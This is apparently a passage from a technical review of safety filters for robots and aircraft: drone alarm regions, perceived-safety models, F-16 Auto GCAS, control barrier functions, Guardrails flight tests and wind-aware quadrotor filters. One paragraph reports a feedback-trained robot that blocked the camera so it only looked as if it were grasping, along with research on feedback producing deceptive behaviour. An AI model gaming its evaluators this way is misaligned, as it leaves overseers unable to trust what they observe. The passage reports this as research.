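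An alarm can also trigger a backup mode. The drone plans 20 steps ahead, and if any planned state is in the suspected unsafe region, it switches to following the nearest recorded safe flight. It returns to its original policy once it is close to that flight and the predicted danger has passed, or after a time limit.

With ε = 0.1, the backup mode reduced the collision rate from 52% to 14% in 50 flights. Forbidding the planner to enter the region reduced it to 32%, and penalising entry reduced it to 30%. With these two methods, the drones took new routes and crashed mostly at the corners of obstacles, where the original policy had provided few examples. The backup mode avoids much of this problem because the original policy keeps control until the alarm. A learned risk predictor from earlier research reduced the rate only to 50%, but its developers had trained it on several hundred failures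 rather than 25.

If the backup never failed, collisions would come only from missed alarms, and the collision rate would be at most 0.1 × 52%, or about 5%. The rate in the 50 flights was higher, but a larger series, with 500 flights for each value of ε, came close to the predicted rates.

For the hardware test, one of the researchers reviewed 100 simulated flights and stopped 52, for reasons such as the drone flying too close above a table or through a ladder. The team chose ε = 0.096 to reduce the rate of unsafe flights to 5%. In 30 real flights, the drone flew higher over the table and avoided flying through the ladder, but 30 flights are too few to verify a 5% rate.

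Exchangeability fails if conditions change after the labelling, for example because sensors drift or hardware wears out. Let d be the *total variation distance* between the old and new distributions of error states, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The region then still covers at least

1 − ε − (2d − d²) N/(N + 1)

of the new error states on average. With 25 examples and ε = 0.05, a shift of d = 0.1 lowers the guaranteed share from 95% to 77%. Feldman and colleagues tested this by collecting crashes from only one side of the room. Misses rose steeply as more test flights started on the other side. When a quarter of the examples came from that side, the miss rate stayed near 5% whatever the mix.

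The assumption also fails when two labellers have different standards. The researchers propose building a region for each labeller and checking whether it covers the other's stops. If not, the system can warn when the robot enters either region.

### A personal parameter for perceived safety

A stop is a yes-or-no judgement. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, use graded ratings to adjust a physical safety measure to each person. For a robot and a person approaching each other at speed v from a distance D, their index is

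[(D − v²/2A − D_min) / (D_max − D_min)]^ρ

Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. A is the robot's maximum deceleration, so v²/2A is its stopping distance. Research on personal space suggests 0.46 m for D_min and 3.7 m for D_max. The exponent ρ is the personal parameter, and a lower value means more tolerance of a nearby robot.

A stationary robot 2.08 m from a person scores 0.5 on the index if that person's ρ is 1, 0.82 if it is 0.29, and 0.25 if it is 2. To keep the index at 0.5 or above, the robot could wait 0.76 m from the person with ρ = 0.29 but would have to stay at least 2.75 m from the person with ρ = 2. For any ρ, the index cannot exceed zero if the robot would come within 0.46 m of the person before it could stop.

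Pandey and colleagues tested the model in a simulated medical evacuation with 61 participants, mainly psychology and computer science students. Thirty were bystanders and 31 played casualties whom the robot carried away. Each participant went through six trials, two in each of three modes: autonomous driving at 0.3 m/s, autonomous driving at 0.75 m/s, and remote control at 0.5 m/s. Participants, who did not know about the remote control, rated their feelings after each trial. The robot used ρ = 1 throughout, and the researchers afterwards fitted ρ to each person's ratings.

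The average ρ was 0.29 for casualties and 0.97 for bystanders. A low ρ means that someone's ratings are high relative to the physical measure. Casualties had the lower ρ even though they rated their general safety at 4.2 out of 7, against 5.5 for bystanders. They presumably expected the robot to come close, since it had to pick them up.

Perceived safety went together with calm, predictability and confidence in the robot. The table gives correlations between participants' ratings and the fitted index.

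| Rating | Bystanders | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Calm | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Predictable | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Robot completed its task | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Trust | 0.29 (not significant) | 0.49 |

The researchers did not vary calm or trust independently, so feeling safe may have made people calm rather than the reverse.

The casualties' average safety rating rose from 3.58 out of 5 in the first trial to 4.11 in the second. The researchers nevertheless concluded that repetition made casualties feel less safe, because the index fell from 0.88 to 0.83. If each person's ρ was the same in both trials, the index could have fallen only because distances or speeds changed, so the ratings are better evidence of how people felt.

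Finally, an algorithm grouped participants by their index. It found four clusters of casualties, with 13, 11, 3 and 3 members, and five clusters of bystanders, with 12, 7, 4, 4 and 2. One participant in each role was an outlier. Pandey and colleagues conclude that robots could adapt to a few types of user. Some clusters had only two or three members, so a larger study might well find different types.

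### Whether people's judgement should be the standard

If the aim is comfort, the person near the robot decides whether it has been met. In *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (Howey, Schreiter and colleagues, 2026), ten factory staff stood still while a large automated vehicle drove around them, and they preferred it to pass at 1.5 to 2 m. A vehicle that passes closer may be objectively safe and still make people reluctant to work near it. Discomfort can also create physical danger. Haney, Ammons and Choi point out in *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot* that a worker's sudden change in movement near a robot can make a collision more likely or more severe.

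People can also recognise harms that they would struggle to define. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes the question of whether a recycling robot should ignore a curious child beside it and keep crushing trash. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons of video clips. Its backflip was more elegant than one learned from a formula that the researchers had spent two hours writing.

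In the same project, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the judges to be grasping it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove that when judges see only part of what happens, training on their feedback can, under certain conditions, produce behaviour that merely looks better. A drone that learned from people's labels of videos could similarly keep a dangerous approach out of view.

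Even with a clear view, people misjudge motion. Wessels, Hecht and colleagues (2023), in *Trial-by-trial feedback fails to improve the consideration of acceleration*, asked 20 people in virtual reality to estimate when an approaching car would reach them. Participants relied on the car's distance and current speed and ignored its acceleration. If a car is traveling at 28 km/h, accelerating at 2 m/s², and will arrive in 5 seconds, this method gives an estimate of 8.2 seconds. After feedback on every trial, participants shortened their estimates for both accelerating cars and cars moving at constant speed. This reduced their average error, but they still could not tell the two apart. Collecting more labels would not remove this kind of bias.

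Feelings can also change while the danger stays the same. Three of Howey and colleagues' participants felt less safe in virtual reality than beside the real vehicle, although they knew the virtual one could not hurt them. In *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction*, Haney, Ammons and Choi found that 56 people working with a virtual robot arm reported less fear as the trials went on. In their mobile-robot experiment, fear did not change significantly with repetition.

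Both positions can be right, because a person who stops a robot is judging both which outcomes are unacceptable and whether the robot can still avoid them. People have to decide which outcomes are unacceptable, but a simulation or a braking test will usually show more accurately than an onlooker whether the robot can still avoid them. When the annotator stopped a drone near the table, the label did not show whether flying that low was itself unacceptable or a collision seemed imminent. Engineers could separate the two judgements by asking people to mark only the unacceptable outcome, then moving the label back by as many time steps as the robot needs to avoid it.

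## Automatic crash prevention on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of an F-16 fighter jet that is about to hit the ground, steers it clear and returns control to the pilot. An onboard computer predicts whether the aircraft can still avoid the ground, but pilots' judgements helped determine how early the computer may act. American F-16s have carried the system since autumn 2014.

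Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness while turning at almost nine times the force of gravity. His jet dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. Around the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

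Warnings had also sounded in the cockpit, but an unconscious pilot cannot respond to them. According to research cited in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025), a pilot is incapacitated for 28 seconds after such a blackout. At 8,000 feet, the student's jet was falling fast enough to reach sea level in less than nine seconds.

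### Switching at the last moment

Auto GCAS is an example of the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs a trusted backup with a primary controller that nobody has fully verified. A switch gives full control to one or the other. In Auto GCAS, the primary controller is the pilot, and the backup is a single manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g.

The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the backup manoeuvre started now. It compares this path with a digital terrain map, to which it adds a safety buffer. As long as the path clears the buffer, the pilot flies as usual. When it no longer does, the computer starts the manoeuvre.

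Suppose an F-16 dives towards flat ground at 45 degrees and a constant 250 m/s. A 5 g pull-up from this dive loses about 450 m of height, so if the wings are already level, the computer has to switch while the aircraft is at least 450 m plus the buffer above the ground. If the aircraft must first roll for two seconds, it drops another 350 m, and the limit rises to 800 m plus the buffer.

Once Auto GCAS takes over, it keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues call this a *latched* design. An unlatched filter returns control as soon as the condition for switching no longer holds. If the pilot were unconscious, the jet would then start to sink again, and control would switch back and forth between the pilot and the filter.

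### Explicit and implicit safe sets

A filter can use an *explicit* safe set, which engineers compute before the robot starts moving. One example is the set of states where the safety value function is at least zero. During operation, the computer only has to check whether the current state is in the set. For an F-16, such a set would depend on speed, dive angle, bank angle and the shape of the ground below, so computing it would take a lot of work.

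Auto GCAS instead uses an *implicit* safe set, which consists of all states from which the recovery manoeuvre would clear the terrain. The computer checks whether the aircraft's current state is in the set by simulating the manoeuvre from that state, without ever computing the whole set. If the terrain or the aircraft changes, engineers only have to update the simulation.

A simulation covers a limited time, so an aircraft that avoids the ground for ten simulated seconds might still hit a mountain in the eleventh. To guarantee safety indefinitely, an implicit filter needs a *backup set*, a small set of states in which the backup controller can always keep the robot safe. A state counts as safe if the simulated path from it avoids failure and ends in the backup set. For a car, the backup set might contain the states in which it is parked. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so engineers may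 use the states in which it circles at a safe height.

A longer simulation lets the filter accept states farther from the backup set, but it also gives small errors in the model more time to grow. Engineers can shorten the simulation by finding a larger backup set in advance, which is harder for complicated vehicles. The computer also checks only a finite number of points along the path, so it does not strictly rule out a collision between those points.

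The implicit set is usually smaller than the maximal safe set, as it was with the gently braking fallback at the wall. In the 45-degree dive, an aircraft that pulls up at 9 g loses only about 230 m of height, so it could still recover from 300 m, where the 5 g manoeuvre would fail. Experimental versions of Auto GCAS for small drones and cargo aircraft choose from three or more manoeuvres. A filter with several manoeuvres can intervene later, because it can wait until only one of them still works.

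Engineers can verify the F-16's single manoeuvre in advance, and pilots recognise it from their training. Other implicit filters can use an unverified backup controller, even a neural network. They store the latest simulated path that passed the check, and if the controller fails to find a new one, the robot follows the stored path to the backup set.

### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

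The developers of Auto GCAS gave it three main requirements, in order of precedence: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance, though they acknowledge that one might expect preventing collisions to come first.

To do no harm, Auto GCAS must let the pilot interrupt a recovery and must not start one during aerial refuelling or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. It also must not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because faulty navigation data, for example, could cause it to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. To avoid interfering, it stays inactive during landings, and pilots can switch it off or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

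By design, these rules leave some crashes unprevented. If a sensor fails and the pilot then loses consciousness, Auto GCAS will detect the failure and not intervene, and the jet will crash. If the system did intervene after sensor failures, it could take control from conscious pilots based on faulty data.

A *nuisance activation* is one that comes before an alert pilot would have acted. Engineers define this using the *time available*, which is how much longer the recovery could be delayed before it would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated the recovery's timing, its aggressiveness and their own anxiety. From these results, the researchers derived a limit of 1.5 seconds, and an activation with less time available than that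 counts as nuisance-free.

In the 45-degree dive, the aircraft loses about 265 m of height in 1.5 seconds. If the wings are level, the computer therefore has to act between 715 m and 450 m above the ground. Errors in the terrain map, the measured position and the predicted manoeuvre must all fit within this range. If they do not, the designers have to accept either nuisance activations or crashes.

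McPherson and colleagues' robots turn before they reach the supervisor's boundary, but Auto GCAS waits until the jet has passed the pilot's boundary, when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. If the jet is still diving, the pilot has probably not noticed the danger or cannot respond. An activation with one second available is therefore justified, although it is strictly a false alarm.

During the system's development, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up", a recovery when no collision was imminent, would probably make pilots switch the system off. They would then lose its protection, so a filter with more false alarms could prevent fewer crashes.

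Altunkaya and Özkol define a nuisance-free recovery as "timely and aggressive". At its lowest point, the aircraft should just touch the edge of the safety buffer, and until then at least one control must be at its permitted limit. A gentle recovery has to start earlier, so a pilot may consider it unnecessary because a harder pull a moment later would have worked.

### Lives saved

According to statistics that Altunkaya and Özkol cite, Auto GCAS saved eight pilots and seven aircraft between 2014, when it was introduced, and 2019. The number of pilots is presumably higher because some F-16s have two seats. They also cite a projection that the system will save nine pilots, 11 aircraft and $400 million over the F-16's remaining service life.

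Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. There is little doubt in the 2016 case, but in another case a distracted pilot might have looked up in time. The count also does not measure how often Auto GCAS activated needlessly or failed to prevent a crash.

Some air forces are still waiting for such systems. A Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, the newspaper 自由時報 reported in *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Taiwan had planned to finish fitting Auto GCAS to its older F-16s that year, but the work will now take until the end of 2028. These jets have analogue flight-control computers that must first be converted to part-digital ones. Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system that can take over an F-16 even if the pilot is unconscious, the newspaper Maariv reported in *עסקה בעשרות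 מיליוני דולרים* on 2 December 2026.

### Control barrier functions

A filter with a *control barrier function* can intervene gradually, unlike a Simplex filter. The two robots carrying furniture are an example. The function h depends on the state, and it is positive inside a safe set and zero on the set's boundary.

To keep the robot in the set, the filter must prevent h from falling below zero. In theory it would be enough to require that h does not decrease when it is exactly zero. In practice, a controller that acts only at discrete moments could jump past the boundary between two of them. The filter therefore limits how fast h may decrease everywhere in the set:

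dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α is positive. If h falls as fast as this rule allows, it follows the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never crosses it. With α = 1 per second, the robot can lose at most 63% of its remaining margin in one second.

For many robots, the rate of change of the state has the form a(x) + B(x)u, where u is the command. The term a(x) describes how the state changes without a command, and B(x) describes the command's effect. By the chain rule, the condition becomes

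∇h(x)·a(x) + ∇h(x)·B(x)u + αh(x) ≥ 0

where ∇h is the gradient of h. In any given state, everything except u is a known number, so the condition is a linear inequality in the command. The filter then picks the permitted command that is closest to the one the task policy asked for:

minimise ‖u − u_task‖², subject to the inequality and the robot's physical limits

This is a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. Computers can solve a small one within each control cycle.

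For the robot that drives towards a wall, let d be the distance, v the speed and u the acceleration, with full braking at u = −2 m/s². The margin that remains after full braking is h = d − v²/4. Its rate of change is −v − vu/2, so the condition becomes

u ≤ 2(αh/v − 1)

At 2 m/s with α = 1 per second, the robot may keep its speed until it is 3 m from the wall. At 2 m it has to brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 1 m it has to brake fully. A larger α delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt. Full braking satisfies the condition whenever h is zero or more, so the quadratic program always has a solution.

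A badly chosen h can make the filter useless. If h were d, its rate of change would be −v, which does not contain u, so the condition could not restrict the command. The acceleration appears only in the second derivative of d, so d has *relative degree* two. An *exponential control barrier function* handles this by applying a condition to the higher derivatives as well.

Altunkaya and Özkol use a barrier function to keep a simulated F-16 above the terrain. They adjust how quickly the aircraft may approach the ground according to its pitch, bank angle and speed, so that the filter acts late and forcefully. The filter needs only the current state, not a predicted path. Further barrier functions check the recovery commands so that the pull-up does not stall or overstress the aircraft. The design prevented a crash in 849 of 850 simulated dives from random starting conditions.

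### Guardrails

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) flight-tested their gradual filter, Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 used as a testbed for autonomous flight. To their knowledge, this was the first use of a control strategy based on barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

Like Auto GCAS, Guardrails simulates a backup manoeuvre from the current state. From the simulated path it computes the number

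h_I(x) = min{ smallest margin to any limit along the path, margin to the backup set at its end }

If h_I is zero or more, the manoeuvre stays within every limit and ends in the backup set. h_I therefore serves as a barrier function for the implicit safe set, although nobody has a formula for the set's boundary.

The backup manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant height, which takes the aircraft away from a geofence, the edge of its permitted airspace. A turn at speed V and bank angle φ has a radius of V²/(g₀ tan φ), where g₀ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 km, so an aircraft heading straight for the geofence must start turning at least that far away. At 75 degrees, 1.1 km would be enough, but the pilot would feel 3.9 g instead of 2 g.

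A quadratic program would need the gradient of h_I, and so the filter would have to compute how the simulated path depends on each part of the starting state. For Guardrails' model, which has eight state variables, this adds 64 equations to the simulation. Guardrails avoids them by mixing the pilot's command with the backup's:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−β max{0, h_I})

λ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has nearly full control, and reaches 1 at the boundary of the safe set, where only the backup's command is applied. The constant β determines how close to the boundary the transition happens.

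The table shows how hard each type of filter would brake the robot when it is moving at 2 m/s, if the robot's task policy commanded constant speed. The barrier filter uses α = 1 per second, and the blending filter uses β = 2 per metre.

| Distance to the wall | Switching | Barrier function | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² | 0.04 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 0.27 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 0 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 0.74 m/s² |
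| 1 m | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |

Blending ignores whether the original command was already safe. If the task policy brakes at 1 m/s² when the robot is 2 m from the wall, the barrier filter leaves the command unchanged, but the blending filter increases the braking to 1.14 m/s².

### Fourteen tests in the air

The team ran 14 tests on five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California in September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits.

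In one test, the permitted load was 0.2 to 4 g, and the pilot pulled hard on the stick to demand far more. Guardrails enforced the upper limit by capping the command, but the measured load still exceeded 4 g by a fraction of a g. In the filter's model, the load follows the command with a simple delay, whereas the real aircraft overshoots.

In another test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor at 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and λ stayed below 1, so the pilot always had some control. When he steered away from a limit, λ quickly fell and he regained nearly full control.

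At the geofence, Guardrails turned the aircraft until it flew parallel to the boundary. For about 25 seconds, the pilot commanded aggressive rolls towards the forbidden side, but with λ near 1 these had little effect. The final tests combined the geofence with the altitude and load limits. In one, the pilot tried several times over ten minutes to break the limits, but the aircraft crossed neither the geofence nor the altitude floor.

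Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate in 14 tests, although the aircraft exceeded the load limit by an amount that is harmless for a jet that can turn at nearly 9 g. The altitude floor was also artificial, so crossing it would not have caused a crash. Even if the tests were independent samples of ordinary use, 14 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19% at 95% confidence. The tests are better evidence that the filter withstands the particular kinds of deliberate attack that were tested.

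Under shared control, when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as λ rose and fell. A filter that took more control near the limit would reduce this motion, but the researchers had prioritized preserving the pilot's authority. Guardrails also began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor, which restricted the pilot more than necessary.

The guarantee depends on a simplified model. It treats the aircraft as a point, neglects wind and assumes the nose points exactly along the flight path. It also leaves out the equation for airspeed, which Guardrails did not control.

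### What drivers prefer

The nuisance criterion favours late, forceful interventions, but Guardrails intervenes early and gently. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in a car-racing simulator with 83 participants, most of whom had little or no racing experience.

Both of their filters used the same neural network, which estimates a function Q(x, u). This is the smallest future margin to failure if the car carries out command u now and then acts as safely as possible. The highest Q available in a state is the safety value V(x). The switching filter let participants drive freely until V reached zero, then replaced their commands with the network's safest ones. The human-centred filter changed the driver's command as little as possible subject to

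Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

If γ is 0.9, a command may use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin. This is a discrete-time barrier condition. If Q is exact, the safest command always meets the condition inside the safe set, because its Q equals V. The filter also needs no equations for the car, since the network learned Q from experience in the simulator.

Participants first drove for five minutes without help. They then drove for ten minutes with the switching filter (29 people), the human-centred filter (29) or no filter (25). The researchers told everyone that they might receive AI assistance, to account for any placebo effect.

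The human-centred filter intervened more often than the switching filter (30.3% of driving time compared with 19.7%), but its corrections were smaller on average (0.184 compared with 0.305). Participants also felt more in control, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied with the human-centred filter. All these differences were statistically significant. Drivers with the human-centred filter left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. The difference in safety between the two filters was not significant, and neither significantly reduced collisions with other cars.

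Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter does not compromise the driver's sense of control compared with having no filter. The evidence for this is weaker than for the comparison between filters, because unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for control and smoothness, and a non-significant difference does not show that the groups were equal.

The comparison may also exaggerate the disadvantage of switching. The network had not been trained to make its safest commands smooth, so the fallback itself may have caused some of the jerkiness. However, participants sat in a stationary seat, so abrupt corrections may have been less unpleasant than they would be on a track.

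These results don't necessarily conflict with the experience from Auto GCAS. The racing drivers were often at their car's limits, and the switching filter overrode them about a fifth of the time. An alert F-16 pilot should almost never experience an activation, so its abruptness matters less. Staying close to the pilot's command is also pointless if the pilot is unconscious.

### When the limit holds but something else fails

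A barrier filter can keep h above zero while other parts of the state get out of control. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) analyses when this can happen.

Consider a cart that balances a pole about a metre long near a line it must not cross. Let p be the cart's distance from the line. Let s be the place, measured from the line in the same way, where the cart would have to stand for the pole to come to rest upright. For small movements, s changes at the rate

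ds/dt = 3(s − p)

with time in seconds. If the pole leans towards the line, s may lie 1 cm beyond it, at −1 cm. A cart that moved 2 cm past the line would bring the pole back. A filter with h = p stops it at the line, and after one second s has reached −20 cm. The pole falls, although the cart has obeyed its constraint perfectly. Keeping the cart further from the line would only make the pole fall faster.

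In this example, s is an *internal state*, a part of the system's state that h and its derivatives do not describe. A system with n state variables has n − r internal states if h has relative degree r. Control theorists have long studied the related problem of holding an output at exactly zero, and they call a system *minimum phase* if its internal states then settle down by themselves.

A barrier filter only keeps h from becoming negative, so h can still vary and influence the internal states, but only with values of zero or more, just as the cart can only use positions on its own side of the line. Choi and colleagues therefore require that some non-negative input can stabilise the internal states. This is easier to satisfy than the older condition, because internal states that settle by themselves need no input. The whole state stays within bounds if the new condition holds along with some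 further requirements, including that the filter lets h decrease fast enough.

The cart's filter has a specification error. Its failure set includes the states beyond the line but omits those in which the pole has fallen. If the failure set included both, the maximal safe set would exclude every state in which the pole leans too far towards the line, so the filter would have to act earlier, while the cart still had room to move under the pole.

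During some of the Guardrails tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The filter did not enforce any limit on speed, and it is unclear whether the pilot or the filter caused the loss. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. When the aircraft is too slow, Auto GCAS does not start a recovery but alerts the pilot to the low speed.

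## A quadrotor whose safe set depends on a model of the wind

Guardrails' model of the F-16 leaves out wind. When a small drone is flying just above the floor, a gust can affect whether it stops in time. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) built a filter that estimates forces such as wind from flight data, derives a safe set from the estimate, and checks during the flight whether the estimate still fits. They tested it on quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors, while a controller was still learning to fly them. Their work extends a method that Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues proposed in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* in 2014.

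The model covers only height and vertical speed, because a separate controller kept the drone steady sideways. It gives the vertical acceleration in m/s² as

k_T u + k_0 − 9.8 + d(x)

Here u is the thrust command, between 0 and 1. The researchers found the constants k_T and k_0 by running the rotors with the drone on a scale. The disturbance d(x) is the acceleration in state x that the rest of the model does not explain. Nobody knows d(x) exactly, so the filter has to assume a bound on it.

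### What a wider or narrower bound does

Suppose that full thrust in still air accelerates the drone upwards at 5 m/s², and that it is descending at 3 m/s. If the filter allows for disturbances of up to D m/s² in either direction, the drone is guaranteed only 5 − D m/s² of braking, so the filter takes over at a height of 3²/(2(5 − D)) m. If the real disturbance is a steady downward push of 1 m/s², the drone needs 1.13 m to stop.

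The last column of the table gives the area of the safe set for descending flight on a chart of height against speed. Each value is a percentage of the area obtained with the correct bound.

| Assumed bound | Filter takes over at | Result | Size of safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 m | Miss, hits the floor at 1.3 m/s | 112% |
| ±0.5 m/s² | 1.00 m | Miss, hits the floor at 1.0 m/s | 106% |
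| ±1 m/s² | 1.13 m | Stops just at the floor | 100% |
| ±2 m/s² | 1.50 m | False alarm, 0.38 m to spare | 87% |
| ±3 m/s² | 2.25 m | False alarm, 1.13 m to spare | 71% |

With a bound of ±4 m/s², the filter would require 4.5 m of height. The experiments took place under a 2.8 m ceiling, so the drone could never descend at this speed. With a bound of ±5 m/s² or more, the worst disturbance would overpower the rotors and the safe set would be empty.

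### Estimating the bound from flight data

The researchers measured d by subtracting the acceleration the model predicts from the acceleration they observed. If the thrust should make the drone hover but the drone accelerates downwards at 1 m/s², d is about −1 m/s² in that state.

A *Gaussian process* extends such measurements to states the drone has not visited. It treats the values of d in different states as normally distributed and correlated, and the correlation fades with distance:

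k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−r²/2)

The constant σ_f is the typical size of d before any measurement. The distance r between the two states combines their differences in height and speed, each divided by a characteristic length. If the only measurement so far is d̂, taken in state x with noise of standard deviation σ_n, the estimate for another state x* has

mean = k(x*, x) d̂ / (σ_f² + σ_n²)

variance = σ_f² − k(x*, x)² / (σ_f² + σ_n²)

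With more measurements, matrices replace the single numbers. The bound at each state is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, which contains d with 95% probability if the assumptions hold.

Suppose σ_f is 1 m/s², σ_n is 0.5 m/s², and the one measurement is −1 m/s². At the measured state, the bound runs from −1.68 to 0.08 m/s². At r = 1 it runs from −2.13 to 1.16 m/s², and far away it is still ±1.96 m/s². The bound is therefore narrow only near states where the drone has flown.

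*Reachability analysis* then computes the safety value function V as before, except that it now assumes the worst disturbance within each state's own bound. The filter passes the learning controller's commands through unchanged until V reaches zero, then switches to the safest command, which is the one that raises V fastest. A smaller correction would be enough if the bound were right, but Fisac and colleagues chose this command because the bound might be wrong.

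### Checking the bound in flight

The guarantee holds only while the real disturbance stays within the bound. Hsu and colleagues distinguish guarantees that cover every disturbance in a stated set from those that hold with a stated probability. This filter combines the two, because it protects against every disturbance in a set, and that set contains the real disturbance with 95% probability at each state. The probability that the bound is right in all states at once is lower.

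Fisac and colleagues proved that the filter can keep the drone safe even if the bound is wrong in some states. V changes continuously, so a drone that starts with V above 0.3 m cannot crash without first passing through a state where V is 0.3 m. If the bound is right in all such states, the safest command can keep V from falling below 0.3 m, however wrong the model is nearer the floor. But the filter has to act when V reaches 0.3 m. If it waits until V is zero, the drone may already be in the region where the model fails.

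Ideally, the filter would continually calculate the probability that at least one such surface exists between the drone and failure. The available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at a time, too few for a useful estimate. The researchers therefore had the filter calculate a local probability instead: that d lies within the bound at the drone's current state, given all measurements so far. If this probability falls below a threshold, the filter takes over, even if V is well above zero.

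For example, suppose an estimate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 m/s² gives a bound of ±1.96 m/s² in some state. If new measurements move the mean to −1 m/s² and the standard deviation stays the same, the probability that d is within the bound falls from 95% to 83%. At a mean of −1.5 m/s², it is 68%. With a threshold of 80%, the filter would take over when the mean reaches about −1.1 m/s², while the estimated disturbance is still inside the bound.

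The safest command then moves the drone towards states with a higher V, which near the floor means climbing. Once confidence recovers, the learning controller may resume. The local check gives a weaker guarantee than the global one. It ensures only that, with a probability at least equal to the confidence, the safest command keeps V from falling at that moment.

### The quadrotor flights

In one experiment, the learning controller started with all its parameters at zero and had to alternate between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The filter used a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s², without the online check. The controller first let the drone fall. The filter applied full thrust, and the drone came to hover just above the floor.

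For a while, control switched back and forth between the learning controller and the filter at the boundary of the safe set. These interventions slowed the learning because the controller could not observe what its overridden commands would have done. The drone never crashed, and after about 40 seconds it managed to climb. After 60 seconds it roughly followed the target heights, and the filter intervened only during fast descents.

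Another flight started with the same bound, but the computer re-estimated it during the flight. After ten seconds it had enough data for a first Gaussian process, and the new safe set was ready about two seconds later. This set was too large, because the estimate was based on few measurements. The drone soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the new bound, and the filter repeatedly stopped it from approaching the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the computer produced a set between the two earlier ones, and the drone went back to following its target.

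The drone later left the initial safe set but always stayed within the final one, even before the computer had calculated it. Judged by the final set, the initial bound would have caused false alarms, and the first re-estimate could have led to misses if the online check had not prevented them. The final set is also an estimate, so staying within it doesn't prove that the drone was objectively safe throughout.

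The researchers then tested an unexpected wind, using a lighter drone and a bound of ±2 m/s², which amply covered the model's errors in still air. After about 45 seconds, they switched on a floor fan that blew sideways and slightly upwards at the drone. The sideways controller worked harder to keep the drone steady, which disturbed its vertical motion. This effect was stronger closer to the floor.

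Without the online check, the drone struck the floor repeatedly. With it, the filter detected the mismatch and kept the drone out of the affected region for the rest of the flight, so the drone stopped following its target at low heights. Fisac and colleagues show one flight with the check and one without, which is enough to show that the mechanism can work but not how often it does.

The set-up also favoured the check, because the drone could measure a weak disturbance before it reached a strong one. A sudden gust just above the floor might have left the drone too little time to climb. The model treats d as a function of height and speed only, so measurements from before the fan started still count as evidence of calm air. The researchers suggest adding time as an input, which would give older measurements less weight.

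### Wind that changes during the flight

Re-estimating the safe set took about two seconds with two state variables. Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Space to Time* that this approach does not suit systems with many variables. The value functions for such systems are neural networks, which cannot be retrained mid-flight.

They instead prepare a family of value functions in advance, one for each rate at which the disturbance might grow. Suppose the disturbance is now 1 m/s², is growing by 0.5 m/s² per second, and can reach at most 3 m/s². The drone then has four seconds to reach a refuge where it can withstand any wind, such as the open air above a city. The filter intervenes if the drone might not get there in time.

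*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a list of candidate models with different winds, drag and payloads. In every control cycle, the filter ranks the candidates by how well they predicted the last few movements. It then applies a barrier condition for the best model, or for all models that did nearly as well. In the paper's simulation, the wind reversed direction three times while the quadrotor flew to its goal, and the filter compared how well 11,341 models predicted the last tenth of a second of movement.

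Both teams compared their filters with wider and narrower assumptions about the wind:

| Simulation | Filter | Runs without a violation | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonkens and colleagues, 50 runs each | Strongest wind everywhere | 100% | Stayed 1.95 from goals on average |
| | Current wind everywhere | 4% | 1.09 |
| | Growing wind | 98% | 0.78 |
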